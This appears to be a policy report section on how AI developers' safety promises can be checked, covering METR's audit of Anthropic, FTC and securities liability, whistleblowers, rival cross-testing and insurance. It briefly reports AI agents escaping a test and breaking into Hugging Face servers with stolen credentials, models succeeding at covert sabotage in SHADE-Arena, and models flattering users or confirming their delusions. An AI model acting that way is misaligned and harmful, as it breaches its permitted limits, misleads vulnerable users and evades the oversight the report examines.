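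METR also checked a claim Anthropic had published about its own research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR received a private version that was less certain. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

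The wording matters because Anthropic's policy treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed by the time of the November assessment.

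Anthropic's public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two. An auditor who only checked whether each statement was true would have passed it. METR found the problem because it could compare the public version with the private one and was free to judge whether the public version gave the right impression.

METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic over the corresponding section of the company's February risk report, concluding that the evidence did not adequately support the claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what had been wrong. Otherwise, a company that corrects its report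 before publication gets credit for a better argument than it originally made.

#### Whether METR is independent

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where someone who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

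Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment. The assessment weakens the charge that METR would be too friendly, since METR criticised Anthropic's wording and disclosed the redactions. But the rules for accountants exist because readers usually can't tell whether a friendship has influenced a report, and most of the evidence here is hidden. The objection about power still stands, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave.

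Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a METR team has had access similar to an employee's since October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have desks and company computers, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. People who work in the building every day should notice more than visitors who ask for documents. But they may also come to see things as their hosts do, which is why some bank regulators rotate the examiners they station inside large banks.

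An evaluator with this much access is also a target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A company that refuses access on security grounds may therefore have a legitimate concern.

#### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company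 was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's reason, that competitors might learn from the evidence, does not apply to confidential readers. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a redacted report for the public and a full one for the board and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and eleven MPs may lack the expertise to assess training data. It could address both concerns by letting experts at the AI Security Institute read the full report and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions.

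### Who counts as an auditor

Anthropic presents METR's access as one way of keeping its promise under the White House accord, whose signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. Another signatory could do much less and still keep the same promise. Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026), a Fortune article, that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest.

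Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain customers if the accord required accredited auditors. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. If one company hired a team of specialists for a year and another paid a consultancy to review a few documents for two weeks, both would have hired an external auditor.

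Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and later audits them, in effect assessing its own work. Listed companies in the US can't use the firm that audits their accounts for many kinds of consulting, but the accord contains no such rule. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, publish their methods and the limits of what they examined, and submit to quality checks by others.

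Anthropic has published its own criteria for evaluators, including that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Accenture, a large consultancy, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. The partnership accounts for a small part of Accenture's revenue, so it may not amount to dependence, but it would at least raise a question about Accenture's independence under a rule like the one for accountants.

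Outside groups have called for common standards for independent evaluation. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares two open letters from these groups with two broader ones. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published the first in September with more than 200 signatures. It sets out minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside companies and calls for these to be standardised and eventually enforced. Researchers at two US think tanks published the second in October with 141 signatures. It calls for shared standards so that evaluations in different countries are comparable. Few people signed more than one of the four letters, which suggests to Pielemeier that the field is poorly coordinated.

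Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. If the planned industry authority did this job instead, the companies that benefit from a lenient report would control the penalty L in the earlier model.

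### Audits as a condition of membership or listing

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which Pielemeier directs, has long audited technology companies without a law requiring the audits. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after criticism of how technology companies had dealt with the Chinese government. Member companies agree to regular assessments of how they respond when governments ask them to censor content or hand over users' data.

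The company chooses and pays an assessor from a GNI-approved list. The assessor examines the company's policies and a number of real cases, such as a police demand for someone's emails. The assessor then reports to GNI's board, which includes human rights groups and investors as well as companies. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles, and the public gets a summary.

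Most AI audits have no reader like this board. Its members can see more than the public, and some have no reason to protect the company. A similar group could have read METR's full report on Anthropic. But the board's standard is lenient, since a company can make good-faith efforts and still get important cases wrong. Companies can also withhold information for legal reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. It had concluded that the companies could not speak freely, even inside GNI, about what the US government made them do.

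A stock exchange can put more pressure on a company than a membership group, because a company that breaks the exchange's rules may lose its listing. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange for companies seeking patient investors, has proposed AI safety standards for the companies it lists. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release of 1 December, states that companies would have to undergo a yearly independent examination of their AI risk policies and safeguards, and report publicly on them.

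The plan has an advantage over the accord and the planned industry authority because the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews an exchange's rules. Investors could also use the audit results, since a serious AI accident could wipe out much of a company's value. However, the exchange's existing *Listing Standards* set out principles and let each company build its own policies around them. If the AI standards work the same way, an auditor might confirm only that a company had followed its own policy. The rules would also apply only to companies that choose this exchange, and a developer that disliked them could list its shares on a larger one.

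## What can make a company's word credible without an outside audit

Few AI developers have let outsiders examine their records the way Anthropic let METR, and the auditors due under the White House accord have no deadline to finish. Until there are more audits, the public has reason to believe a developer's promise only if a breach could be discovered some other way or if breaking the promise would hurt the developer.

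### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could argue that nothing but an audit will do:

1. A standard is credible only if outsiders can tell who follows it.
2. Companies gain from breaches that outsiders cannot see.
3. Only an independent examiner with inside access can reveal such breaches.
4. So standards without independent verification are not credible.

The first premise is weaker for promises that a company has its own reasons to keep. Outsiders can't see how a developer guards its model weights, but a theft could hand its most valuable product to a rival, so they can expect it to take some care, though not enough. A company will spend up to what it stands to lose itself, and if the thieves used the model to build a weapon, most of the damage would fall on other people. The premise therefore still holds for the promises that matter most to the public.

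The second premise is true only if the breach stays hidden or does the company little harm when it comes out. In the earlier model of compliance, a company shirks when it would save more than it can expect to lose from being caught. A developer that skips a safety test has to rely on the engineers who would have run it to keep quiet, and some of them will later work for competitors. The law affects how much the company loses if one of them talks.

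The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Members of the public, regulators, employees, rivals and insurers might each reveal a breach that the company would prefer to hide.

### Promises that anyone can check

A missing document is easy to notice. Critics needed no inside access to see that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Anyone can also ask a released model for attack code and see whether it refuses.

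Other breaches leave evidence on someone else's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. That month Anthropic reported three incidents involving Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, from one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The public learned of these failures without an audit of either company. But most of the reports came from the companies, and outsiders can't count the incidents that a company missed or didn't disclose.

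Publishing a promise lets outsiders check only part of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on the timing of risk reports, redactions and how the company selects outside reviewers. Readers can see whether a report appears on time and comes with a review, but not whether it leaves out a bad test result.

### Deception law and the FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that what a company said, implied or left out was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and mattered to the customer's choice. The FTC normally presumes that safety claims matter, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

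Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model for cyberattack skills before release, then skips the test for one model. Even if no law required the test, the developer has told its customers something false. If it had advertised only that it takes cyber risks seriously, the FTC would have little to check its conduct against.

The FTC has used this law to make a company's promises binding. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order requiring outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first offence usually leads to an order without a fine, so a company often faces a large financial penalty only if it then violates the order.

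On 30 September 2026, a day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials are important because a deception case compares a company's public statements with its own records. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

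With these powers, the third premise partly holds. An agency that can compel documents and testimony is an independent examiner with inside access, and a company can't decline its requests the way Anthropic could decline METR's. But the FTC investigates when it already suspects something, whereas an auditor checks even if no one has complained. The FTC's confirmation of an investigation is also not a finding that either company deceived anyone.

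Deception law also fits some AI risks badly because it protects customers. The people most at risk from a model that helps design a virus may never have used the model or read its maker's marketing. A group of state attorneys general has sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. These laws suit that case better than they would suit a company's failure to test whether its model could help design a virus.

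Enforcement may also depend on politics. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force, and Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. If companies think the FTC chooses its targets for political reasons, they will be less confident that keeping their promises will protect them.

The FTC's probe of OpenAI and Anthropic could make voluntary audits harder to arrange. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that the FTC planned to request information from the evaluator METR. A developer that expects government lawyers to obtain an evaluator's notes may show the evaluator less.

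### What a stock market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public takes on a second kind of liability. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in an initial public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before the sale. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. To sue over a later statement, investors generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A special protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

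Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Between those dates, it twice amended what it told investors about a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI dramatically accelerates progress. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 10 November it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

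*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the second amendment with Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety report on that model. In the card, dated a day before the amendment, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements don't conflict, because the card covers only one model, whereas the amendment concerns the future direction of Anthropic's research. Still, someone who read only the card would have missed the more important news.

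Fear of lawsuits may have made Anthropic more forthcoming, but the timing doesn't prove it, because METR published its own assessment between the two amendments. That gave Anthropic another reason to update its position.

This liability is easier to enforce when a safety claim is specific. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, arguing that Massey had misled them about safety, including by reporting a false accident rate. A judge let the case go ahead, and the company that had bought Massey settled for $265 million. By contrast, a federal appeals court in 2019 dismissed a case against the health insurer Cigna, partly because its statements about integrity and compliance were too general for investors to rely on.

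Securities regulators don't check whether a prospectus is true. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy. The law also protects people as investors, so a danger that would hurt outsiders without affecting the share price might not be material. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public.

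Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, not members of the public harmed by a bad decision.

### What employees can reveal

Employees know things no regulator would think to ask about. An engineer can tell whether a team ran a biology test properly or rushed it the night before a launch, but the employer can punish the engineer for telling anyone.

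On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust and gave no further details.

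The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

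Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI needs rules on confidential information, and safety researchers can break them. A company could also use such a rule against people whose work had become inconvenient. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's silence about the details leaves its remaining staff guessing what they may tell an evaluator. The three researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, METR and others will learn less when they next interview staff.

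California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list. Breaking the company's own published safety framework can violate SB 53, but breaking the White House accord does not in itself violate it. An employee would therefore be safer reporting a breach of the framework to the state than reporting a breach of the accord to METR.

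A stock market listing brings further protection. An employee who gives the Securities and Exchange Commission original information about a fraud on investors can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The award could exceed a career's salary, but it helps only when the broken promise also misled investors.

Employees can speak publicly without revealing secrets. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed these comments while still working there. It is to Anthropic's credit that a senior employee could do this. But Coxon and Hubinger were warning about the industry's direction,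 and their comments don't show whether Anthropic had broken a particular commitment.

### Rivals testing each other's models

Competitors have the skill to test a frontier model and a reason to find its flaws. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August.

Neither company found the other's models seriously misaligned, but both found problems. According to Techzine (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users, and sometimes confirmed their delusions. VentureBeat reports that Claude models also succeeded more often at subtle sabotage in SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly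 sabotage a task.

These results are believable partly because they were unflattering to both companies. OpenAI knew about the finding on delusions, so Anthropic could not have hidden it as easily as an internal result. Each company also ran tests that the other had not designed its models to pass.

Both companies had limited access, however. They tested only models that were already public, through developer interfaces, with some external safeguards relaxed. They could see how a model behaved but not whether its maker had tested it before release, what the maker's managers had known, or how the maker used unreleased models. Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model did not work well with Anthropic's testing tools. The companies did not aim for an exact comparison, so readers can't use the results to rank the models.

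The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies described as unrelated to the tests. Even if the dispute was unrelated, a check that either company can end at any time is weak. Companies that test each other repeatedly might also become lenient, since each knows the other will test it next.

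A rival can also sue for false advertising under US law, and the lawsuit can force the other company to hand over internal documents. An AI developer might hesitate to sue, though, because its competitor's lawyers could then demand its documents too.

### Whether insurers can discipline developers

An insurer could reward careful companies with lower premiums. Suppose a policy pays out $1 billion after a serious accident, and good safeguards cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected annual cost falls from $20 million to $10 million. If it passes on the saving, the developer has $10 million a year to spend on safeguards.

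The insurer has to know which developers are careful. It could send in its own experts, who would do much the same job as an outside auditor. It could instead ask the developer to fill in a questionnaire and refuse to pay if the answers prove false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a company's cyber policy after an attack, because the company had overstated its use of a basic login safeguard, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. The threat of losing cover gives a company a reason to be honest, but Travelers learned of the overstatement only after the attack.

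Potential losses from frontier AI are also too large and too unfamiliar for insurers to price well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the premium would reflect only 2% of the harm. It is also easier for insurers to exclude AI claims than to work out which companies are careful. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, has offered clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

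Nuclear power shows that insurance can work better when a law shapes it. If a reactor accident exhausts the operator's insurance, US law requires every other operator to pay into a common pool, which gives them all a financial reason to care how the worst plant is run. AI developers have no such pool, and there is little sign that insurers currently influence how any of them tests or releases a frontier model.

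### Why liability can weaken promises

Penalties make a company's promise more believable, but also more expensive to give. Suppose a developer expects that promising to fix every serious jailbreak within 30 days would win it $5 million in extra business. Even with a good team, it thinks there is a 5% chance of missing a deadline and losing $200 million in a lawsuit. The expected cost is $10 million, so its lawyers change "within 30 days" to "promptly". The team may work just as hard, but outsiders can no longer check whether its fixes are on time.

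The Massey and Cigna cases give companies a reason to keep their claims general, since the specific claims led to a settlement and the general ones didn't count. Securities law also treats warnings and promises differently. Warning of a danger protects a company against investors who later complain that they didn't know, so companies have good reason to list dangers at length, but a promise to prevent the danger gives those investors something to sue over. Anthropic's filing fits this pattern. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

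The State of AI, a newsletter, said that a frank filing by Anthropic would help plaintiffs' lawyers, while a reassuring one would contradict what the company's alignment lead had said in public. Employees' freedom to speak thus counteracts the company's incentive to be vague.

It is hard to show that liability has already made AI companies promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause eight months before it filed to go public, citing competition and unreliable tests. Under the accord, companies "will aim to" hold a board meeting. That wording looks like a lawyer's, but companies also wrote vaguely in 2023, when a lawsuit over a safety pledge was less likely.

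Lawmakers can reduce the problem by excusing honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. They can also require every developer to make certain specific promises, so that no company gains by staying vague. The second remedy is stronger, but the promises would no longer be voluntary.

### How much silence proves

Even without an audit, regulators, employees and rivals can reveal breaches that the public can't see. But an audit produces evidence even when nothing has gone wrong. Without one, outsiders have to judge a company partly by the absence of bad news.

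A clean record is better evidence that a company kept its word when breaches are more likely to come out. Suppose 30% of companies break a certain promise, and nobody ever makes a false accusation. If one breach in ten becomes public, a company with a clean record still has a 28% chance of having broken its promise, so the record is almost no evidence that it kept it. If half of all breaches become public, the chance falls to 18%. If an auditor catches nine in ten, it falls to 4%. These figures are invented, but they show why better protection for whistleblowers also helps honest companies by making their clean records more convincing.

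The table sorts typical commitments by the least intrusive evidence that could reveal a breach. An employee might expose a breach of any of them, so "inside audit" marks only those where outsiders would otherwise have to rely on an unusually well-placed employee or an accident.

| Commitment | What could show a breach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Public evidence | The framework may be vague |
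| Publish regular risk reports | Public evidence | A report may omit bad results |
| Label AI-made images | Public evidence | Someone has to know that the image came from the company's model |
| Make released models refuse dangerous requests | Substitute: rivals, researchers or government testers | They see only the models they can use |
| Keep models out of other people's computers | Substitute: the owners of those computers | An intrusion may leave no trace they notice |
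| Test every model before release | Substitute: employees or a subpoena | Someone has to speak up or become suspicious |
| Tell investors when the company crosses a safety threshold | Substitute: employees or a securities lawsuit | The company judges whether it has crossed it |
| Protect employees who raise concerns | Substitute: the employees and the courts | Both sides may dispute why someone was dismissed |
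| Limit access to model weights | Inside audit | Access records can be incomplete |
| Monitor models used inside the company | Inside audit | The auditor has to see unreleased models |
| Test hard enough to find dangerous abilities | Inside audit with access to the model | Experts may disagree about what is enough |
| Report every serious incident | Inside audit of the company's records | The company may not have recorded the incident |
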